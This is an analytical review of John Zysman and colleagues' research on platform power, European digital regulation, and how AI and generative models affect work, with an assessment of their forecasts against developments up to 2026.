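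A lecturer at Stanford's business school praised the framework but asked for "real data, not a set of anecdotes". Government statistics on platform work were poor, and the best available figures came from the research institute of the bank JPMorgan Chase. An associate professor at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa welcomed the rejection of determinism but listed questions it left open, including whether newcomers or established firms would lead the change and whether every country should try to be at the forefront.

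The response from Aalto University in Finland bears directly on the Danish example. Nordic welfare states pay for social protection with heavy taxes that depend on conventional employment. If platforms replace those jobs, they weaken the system that was supposed to cushion the change. Kenney and Zysman had noted that the Nordic countries were debating their social policies, but not that platforms might erode the tax base.

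A vice president of the Kauffman Foundation published a fifth response, *Politics of the Platform Economy*, in the autumn. It supported the essay's view of welfare, citing research from several countries that linked stronger social protection with more and better entrepreneurship. Kauffman had hosted the conference where the project began and helped fund some of the later papers, so this support counts for less than the criticism in the other responses.

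### Platforms as regulators

In *The Next Phase in the Digital Revolution*, published in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, Zysman and Kenney (2018) cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that only 0.9 per cent of American adults had actively earned income on online platforms in June 2016. They also acknowledged that platforms might have made casual work more visible without increasing it.

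They responded by shifting the emphasis from the number of workers to the power of owners. They argued that digital platforms are "regulatory structures". An electricity company decides what its customers pay, but a platform also decides whom its users can meet, what they can offer and what happens if they break a rule. The owner writes these rules into code that users and governments generally cannot inspect, and protects the code as a trade secret.

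Private rules can also displace public ones. Zysman and Kenney pointed out that regulated taxis and hotels are barred from discriminating among customers. It was unclear whether Uber drivers and Airbnb hosts had the same duty, or who should enforce it. They noted that the answer depends partly on whether officials treat Uber as a technology or a transport business.

The argument is persuasive, though the idea of a private owner who makes rules is not new. Shopping centres and stock exchanges also set terms for the businesses that depend on them. Platforms differ because their software enforces rules automatically and their owners can change those rules overnight for millions of people. Zysman and Kenney supported the claim with examples and legal reasoning but did not measure how often owners use this power to users' disadvantage.

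### Polanyi's double movement

If platforms govern, the people they govern will probably push back. To describe this reaction, Zysman and his colleagues drew on Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi argued that governments had created the market economy by turning land, labour and money into things to buy and sell. He called these "fictitious commodities" because nobody had produced them for sale. The results were so disruptive that society demanded protection, which in Western Europe eventually led to the welfare state. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the reaction against it the "double movement".

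Gernot Grabher and Jonas König had applied this account to platforms and proposed data as another fictitious commodity. A person who presses Facebook's "like" button wants to show approval, not to manufacture data. Kenney and colleagues were doubtful. They argued that winemakers had regarded grape skins as waste until somebody found a way to make grappa from them, and that this did not make grape skins a fictitious commodity. Land, labour and money were also each tied to a social class (landlords, workers and capitalists), while data was not. But they conceded that platform companies now held far more data than the modern state, which had once been its greatest collector. They wrote that this might justify the term after all, but left the question open.

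Kenney and his co-authors were more certain about the power of platforms, which they compared to a telephone switchboard, where every connection goes through the operator. They preferred this image to the common description of platforms as networks, which suggests that members deal with one another freely. For example, a website that Google does not list can hardly reach the public, however good it is.

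The double movement is more conjecture than finding. Kenney and his co-authors could cite the dispute in California over whether Uber drivers were employees, and the unemployment benefits that some gig workers received during the pandemic. These were scattered events, and the co-authors end the paper by asking whether the pandemic would provoke a broader response. The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can count any new regulation as part of the reaction and, if there is none, say the reaction has yet to come.

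### From competition law to regulation

By 2022 there was more evidence of a reaction, and Cioffi, Kenney and Zysman argued in *Platform power and regulatory politics* (2022) that it had begun. John Cioffi, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, and a former lawyer, brought a knowledge of regulation that the earlier papers lacked. Many of the platforms' opponents were businesses with their own interests, such as Walmart, a rival of Amazon, and newspapers competing with Facebook, so the three did not present the reaction as a popular uprising. They also noted that the reaction Polanyi described had included fascism as well as social democracy.

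Their main claim was about the kind of law governments would use. Competition law generally works after the event and one case at a time, and courts had come to judge harm mainly by the prices consumers pay. This suits a company that acts without seeking permission first, because by the time it loses a case, its rivals may have gone, and it can pay the fine and keep the market. Regulation sets general rules in advance and can protect interests other than low prices, such as privacy.

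Cioffi and his co-authors saw a shift towards regulation in two laws that the European Commission proposed in December 2020. The Digital Markets Act would impose duties on very large "gatekeeper" platforms without requiring proof that they dominated a market. The Digital Services Act would set rules for a much wider range of platforms, including on consumer protection and the transparency of their terms. Cioffi and his co-authors expected the Digital Services Act to be the better guide to future regulation, because the Digital Markets Act did little to stop platforms from buying their competitors. They also warned that detailed rules might protect the largest platforms by making compliance too expensive for smaller firms.

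The texts of the two proposals are solid evidence that European policy was changing. Cioffi and his co-authors also forecast that this would restrain the platforms, but that was conjecture, and they hedged it heavily. Both laws passed later in 2022, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. These were the first large penalties under either law, and they were fines, the remedy that Cioffi and his co-authors had considered too weak. Competition law also remained in use. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, although he later declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

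### How much work do platforms affect?

By the 2022 paper, Zysman and Kenney had shifted their focus well away from gig companies. In a note, they and Cioffi described Uber, Lyft and Airbnb as "of marginal importance" and said these firms had not proved their businesses could last. (Uber reported its first annual operating profit as a public company for 2023.) Yet most research on platform work was still about such companies. A European survey, for example, covered 52 platforms, 40 of which offered transport, delivery or domestic work.

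Garcia Calvo, Kenney and Zysman completed a reply to this research in October 2022 and published it the next year. Angela Garcia Calvo, of Henley Business School, is also a research associate at BRIE. They distinguished three views of platform work:

- The narrow view covers paid services that people arrange through labour platforms such as Uber, Deliveroo and Upwork.
- The broad view adds people who sell goods through platforms and those who make videos, apps or other content for them.
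- The systemic view also takes in the platforms' own employees, users whose unpaid activity generates data, and workers in industries that platforms have reorganised, such as advertising.

Garcia Calvo and colleagues preferred the broad view for studying policy, because a seller on Etsy and a driver for Uber both depend on a platform owner who can change the terms at will. They wrote that sellers and creators "without any doubt" earn more in total than workers on labour platforms. This is plausible, but they gave no figures and said that measuring the categories was beyond the scope of the paper. Their best number for the wider claim came from earlier work by Kenney, Bearson and Zysman, which found platforms in 70 per cent of American service sectors, containing 5.2 million establishments. That figure measures how widespread platforms are, but not how much of the work in those establishments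 they have changed, since a restaurant with an online listing and one that depends on delivery apps are in the same sector.

The systemic view is the hardest to test because it covers almost everyone who uses the internet. Other scholars resisted expanding the subject. Azzellini, Greer and Umney (2022), in *Why platform capitalism is not the future of work*, complained that researchers had criticised conditions on platforms but not the larger story about them.

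The broad view has a practical use. The European Union was then considering a directive, adopted in 2024, to help platform workers claim employee status. This may help couriers, but as Garcia Calvo and her co-authors pointed out, it is difficult to apply to Amazon sellers or YouTubers. Kenney and the management scholar Donato Cutolo had suggested regulating the contracts between platforms and such people instead, for instance by forbidding platforms to apply new terms retroactively.

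## Artificial intelligence, its governance and work, from 2018

Zysman came to artificial intelligence (AI) through his work on platforms, which gather much of the data that AI needs. In 2018 Zysman and Kenney asked whether an economy of platforms and automated systems could "provide real and rising incomes with reasonable levels of equality". They thought policy and corporate strategy would determine the answer.

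Zysman pursued that question through WITS, a Berkeley project he convened for BRIE and for CITRIS, a University of California technology institute where he also directed research on the future of work. The project studied "intelligent tools and systems", his umbrella term for software and machines that use data, computing power and AI to do or guide work. The German labour ministry and the Kauffman Foundation helped pay for the research. The Weizenbaum Institute's *John Zysman, Ph.D* lists him as a research fellow in Berlin in autumn 2019.

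According to Zysman, Kenney and Tyson (2019) in *Beyond Hope and Despair*, economists broadly agreed that many jobs would disappear and that enough new ones would be created to replace them. But estimates of the loss ranged from 9 per cent of employment to 50 per cent of tasks, which are different measures. Economists did not know how fast the change would come, or whether trade or technology was displacing more workers. (Zysman later cited the paper as *Beyond Hype and Despair*.)

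Zysman and his co-authors were more interested in how executives think. A firm that regards its workers as a cost will use a new tool to replace them (automation), while one that regards them as an asset may use the same tool to extend what they can do (augmentation). The three thought business writing about how to win in the market would influence this choice as much as the facts would.

*Work in an Era of Intelligent Tools and Systems*, a note by Kenney, Zysman and colleagues for the German ministry, reported preliminary research on the car industry. Firms that treated information technology as a substitute for labour averaged $10,000 less in productivity per worker than firms that treated it as a complement. This is encouraging, but the attitude may not have caused the difference, because well-run firms may both trust their workers and choose better machines.

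Zysman's main partner on AI was Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on making advanced AI safe and beneficial. Nitzberg became BRIE's director of technology research. At a meeting that CITRIS describes in *The "Future of Work" addressed in Silicon Valley Forum*, he argued for collaborating with the technology instead of replacing people. He said a program might detect a disease correctly 99 per cent of the time, but the remaining 1 per cent of patients might die.

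### Machine learning as statistics

In *Governing AI* (2020), a paper for the Wilson Center, Zysman and Nitzberg began by explaining machine learning. Programmers fit the software to data instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, the system adjusts millions of parameters until its outputs match the examples. It then calculates the most likely output for a new input. Zysman and Nitzberg called this "context-dependent statistical inference" and inferred several limits of machine learning from it.

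Zysman and Nitzberg wrote that the main limitation of such a system was that it works poorly outside its training data. It can diagnose tumours more accurately than oncologists, they wrote, but it cannot have a hunch about a peculiar shape. It also has no general model of the world. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow because the driver knows what balls are for, but a system that has only learned correlations between pixels does not. They concluded that AI could not yet reason about causes, understand emotion or use judgement.

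They therefore wanted governments to concentrate on specific uses of AI, such as face recognition and sentencing, and to leave aside artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability in all areas. They thought it "fanciful to legislate about something that does not yet exist". In an endnote, however, they accepted that the limits of current systems did not rule out general AI, and that more and more researchers thought it possible.

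This part of the argument had a weakness from the start, because Zysman and Nitzberg described general AI as a simulated human with self-awareness and empathy. They were right that nobody was close to building one, but a system could do most kinds of paid work without either quality, and a government would have reason to prepare for that.

### Governing the toolbox

Zysman and Nitzberg thought regulating algorithms directly was unpromising. Even an expert who reads the code of a deep-learning system may be unable to explain a particular decision, and companies protect the design as intellectual property. They preferred to look at how algorithms are used in each sector, because a mistaken diagnosis matters much more than a mistaken advertisement for shirts.

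They also warned officials against treating political questions as technical ones and using AI to settle them. Their example was an engineer who ran for mayor of Grenoble and believed there was a single best way to collect rubbish. The best way depends on a political decision about whether rich and poor districts should get the same service. This argument is the most durable part of the paper because it holds however capable the software becomes.

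Nitzberg and Zysman (2022) developed the argument in *Algorithms, data, and platforms*, published in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. They compared AI to electricity and argued that it cannot be governed separately from data, computing power and platforms, which belong to the same toolbox. The large platform firms own much of that toolbox and, unless governments regulate them, set the working rules for data and algorithms, as Zysman had argued about platforms generally. Rules for one part of an economy can also influence how technology develops in another. In a note, Nitzberg and Zysman suggested that the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 kept petrol cheap, which helped Ford's Model T and shut out the electric car.

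By 2022 Nitzberg and Zysman wanted general principles for AI as well as rules for each sector. They were less ambitious about international rules. In 2020 they had expected global talks to produce little beyond statements of good intentions, since China and the West were unlikely to agree on face recognition. They now proposed interoperability, under which countries with different political systems keep their own rules but make them compatible enough for technology and trade to cross borders. They added that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made even this harder.

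Later laws partly support their view. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but it also regulates the makers of general-purpose models, whatever the use. That second part fits the toolbox argument less well. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI the same year, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed it. China did not, and the treaty leaves each country wide freedom in how to comply, so their low expectations of a global agreement still look sound. Interoperability helps a company that sells in several countries, but it does little about a dangerous model that one government permits and anyone abroad can download.

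### "Routine-biased technological change on steroids"

Zysman worked with Tyson again when he wrote about jobs. Economists use "routine-biased technological change" to mean technical change that replaces people mainly in tasks that follow set procedures, such as bookkeeping and assembly-line work. In 2022 Tyson and Zysman described AI as routine-biased technological change "on steroids", because it made robots capable of less predictable physical work and was moving into office tasks that were not strictly routine.

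They distinguished three effects of automation: it displaces workers from some tasks, raises demand for them in the tasks that remain, and creates new tasks. Displacement can happen immediately, while the two benefits may take decades and appear in other towns. They argued that over the previous thirty years displacement had accelerated and the benefits had been disappointing.

Few firms yet used AI, so nearly all of Tyson and Zysman's evidence came from earlier machines and software. In the OECD countries, middle-skill occupations' share of employment fell by 11 per cent between the mid-1990s and the late 2010s, while the high-skill share grew by 9 per cent and the low-skill share by 3 per cent. Wages also lagged behind productivity. The United States had the worst record on inequality. German firms faced the same technology and foreign competition, and Tyson and Zysman attributed Germany's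 better record to its collective bargaining, works councils and training system. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence for Zysman's long-held view that institutions shape a technology's effects.

Tyson and Zysman forecast that over the next ten years there would be enough jobs but too few good ones. Employment would shift from office support, production and warehousing towards health care, education, technology and the arts, with growth concentrated in high-wage occupations. AI would add little to the risk for factory workers, but it would displace routine back-office workers. They thought most work that needs creativity, strategy or social skill was "not directly in the crosshairs of current AI", and listed managers, artists, teachers and plumbers among those whose skills it could not replace.

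To improve this outlook, they recommended lifelong training, social benefits for workers in every kind of business, and income support for people who stay in low-wage jobs. They also criticised tax systems that make it cheaper to buy a machine than to employ a person.

### Firms before tasks

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the year of that forecast. It uses generative AI, which produces text, images or code after training on large amounts of data. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a discussion paper for the Weizenbaum Institute, Zysman and Nitzberg (2024) considered what difference this technology would make.

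They began by rejecting the usual method, which lists the tasks in today's jobs and asks which ones a machine could do. Tasks result from decisions about what to sell and how to make it, so a study that starts with tasks is "beginning at the end". The method also leaves out the cost of the tools and the jobs that do not exist yet. The criticism is good, and also applies to Zysman's earlier work, since he and Tyson had organised their 2022 paper around tasks.

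Zysman and Nitzberg proposed asking which industries are most exposed, how firms in them might gain an advantage, and who makes the decisions. A study by Susan Helper and colleagues shows why the last question matters. Managers who believed that shop-floor workers know things nobody else does used robots to assist them, while managers who wanted to separate thinking from manual work used robots to replace workers and more often brought in outside firms to install the machines.

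Their historical example was the cheap American grain that flooded Europe in the late nineteenth century. Germany and France protected their farmers with trade barriers, while the Danes fed the grain to cows and pigs and built a dairy industry. Nobody would have predicted the Danish shift to dairy from a list of the tasks on a Danish wheat farm.

The second main claim was that humans must stay "in the loop". Language models make up facts, and nobody can work backwards from an answer to see how the model reached it. Zysman and Nitzberg noted that the old saying "code is law" no longer held, because a language model's code does not determine what it will write. People would therefore have to train the systems, curate their data and judge their output. As further support, they wrote that people and AI together play chess better than either does alone, but by then a human partner added little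 to the best chess programs.

The paper is itself an example of this arrangement. According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude generated the first draft, which Zysman and Nitzberg revised and rewrote. The published text wrongly places the launch of ChatGPT in early 2023, an error that human review did not catch, whether it came from Claude or from the two men.

Third, Zysman and Nitzberg speculated that rich countries might soon worry about too few workers instead of too few jobs. Populations are ageing, and the sociologist Florian Butollo had argued that automation makes production more complex and so creates new kinds of work.

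Finally, they wanted a non-profit consultancy to show firms how to make money by augmenting their workers. Government, business and labour organisations would fund it jointly, respected business leaders would run it at first, and some clients would pay only if the advice proved useful. The idea came partly from postwar France. Stephen Cohen had long argued that the French planners re-educated businessmen as well as allocating capital, and a former head of the Trésor agreed in his memoirs.

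In his 1983 book, Zysman argued that French officials could change what firms did because they controlled credit. The proposed consultancy would have only its advice to offer, and it would be competing with firms that sell quicker ways to cut the payroll.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The July 2024 paper is Zysman's last known statement on AI and work. Its claims about the technology have become outdated faster than its claims about firms.

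Zysman and Nitzberg had written that large models lacked basic logical inference. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics.

A system that could handle only cases similar to its training data could not have done this. Yet these models are still neural networks trained on data, as in 2020. Zysman and Nitzberg described the method correctly, but the limits they described did not follow from it.

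The proofs also complicate the case for keeping humans in the loop. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Where software can verify an answer, people are no longer the only safeguard against made-up answers. Software cannot check most legal advice or medical judgement this way, and the 2024 argument still holds in those areas.

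In programming, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a spring 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, describes tools such as Claude Code, which reads and changes a program's files instead of suggesting single lines. Programmers can hand over debugging and testing to it, but they still set the tasks, so a human remains in the loop, as Zysman and Nitzberg expected. The effect on employment depends on how many programmers this requires, which their principle does not specify.

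They qualified their claims more carefully in some papers than in others. In 2024 they said they did not know whether the limits would "remain entrenched or be resolved", and called their conclusions speculation. The 2020 paper, however, stated that an AI system could never build a rocket after analysing a book on rocketry, and its endnote on general AI does little to qualify that claim. The note for the German ministry called fears that general AI would replace people "unfounded", which is hard to defend now that the same kind of model proves theorems, rewrites software and drafts legal briefs.

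### Jobs and productivity in 2026

Parts of the forecast about good jobs already look doubtful. Tyson and Zysman expected employment in technology to grow and mentioned concern about a shortage of software engineers, but Baily and colleagues cite evidence that growth in demand for programmers slowed noticeably after ChatGPT's release. The arts also look less secure, since by 2024 Zysman and Nitzberg listed poetry, music and images among the things generative AI could make.

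Employers are also asking for different skills. According to the same review, 31 per cent of job postings in the information sector, where much programming is done, mentioned AI or related skills in May 2026, up from 10 per cent in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7 per cent. Slower growth in demand for programmers is some evidence against the expectation that high-wage occupations would lead job growth, but programming is only one occupation. The slowdown also does not suggest a labour shortage in that field, though Zysman and Nitzberg had raised shortages only as a possibility.

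Their expectation that firms would adopt generative AI more slowly than its sellers claimed has held up better. They also predicted that a few leading firms would move quickly and the rest would trail. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey, almost entirely of smaller companies, in which roughly 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026. In a McKinsey survey weighted towards large corporations, the figure was 88 per cent. They also cite a Gallup survey in which half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

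That may be why AI's effect on productivity is hard to see. The economist Gita Gopinath told GZERO Media (2026) in April that American productivity had been strong, but there was no clear economy-wide evidence that AI had caused the gains. Baily and colleagues also consider the effect uncertain so far, but expect AI to raise productivity growth because it is widely useful and may speed up research.

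Tyson and Zysman's gloomiest prediction was that inequality would grow and labour's share of income would go on falling. This will be hard to test even with good figures, because the share was falling long before generative AI. A further fall alone would not distinguish the effect of AI from that of the tax rules and weaker unions they also blamed.
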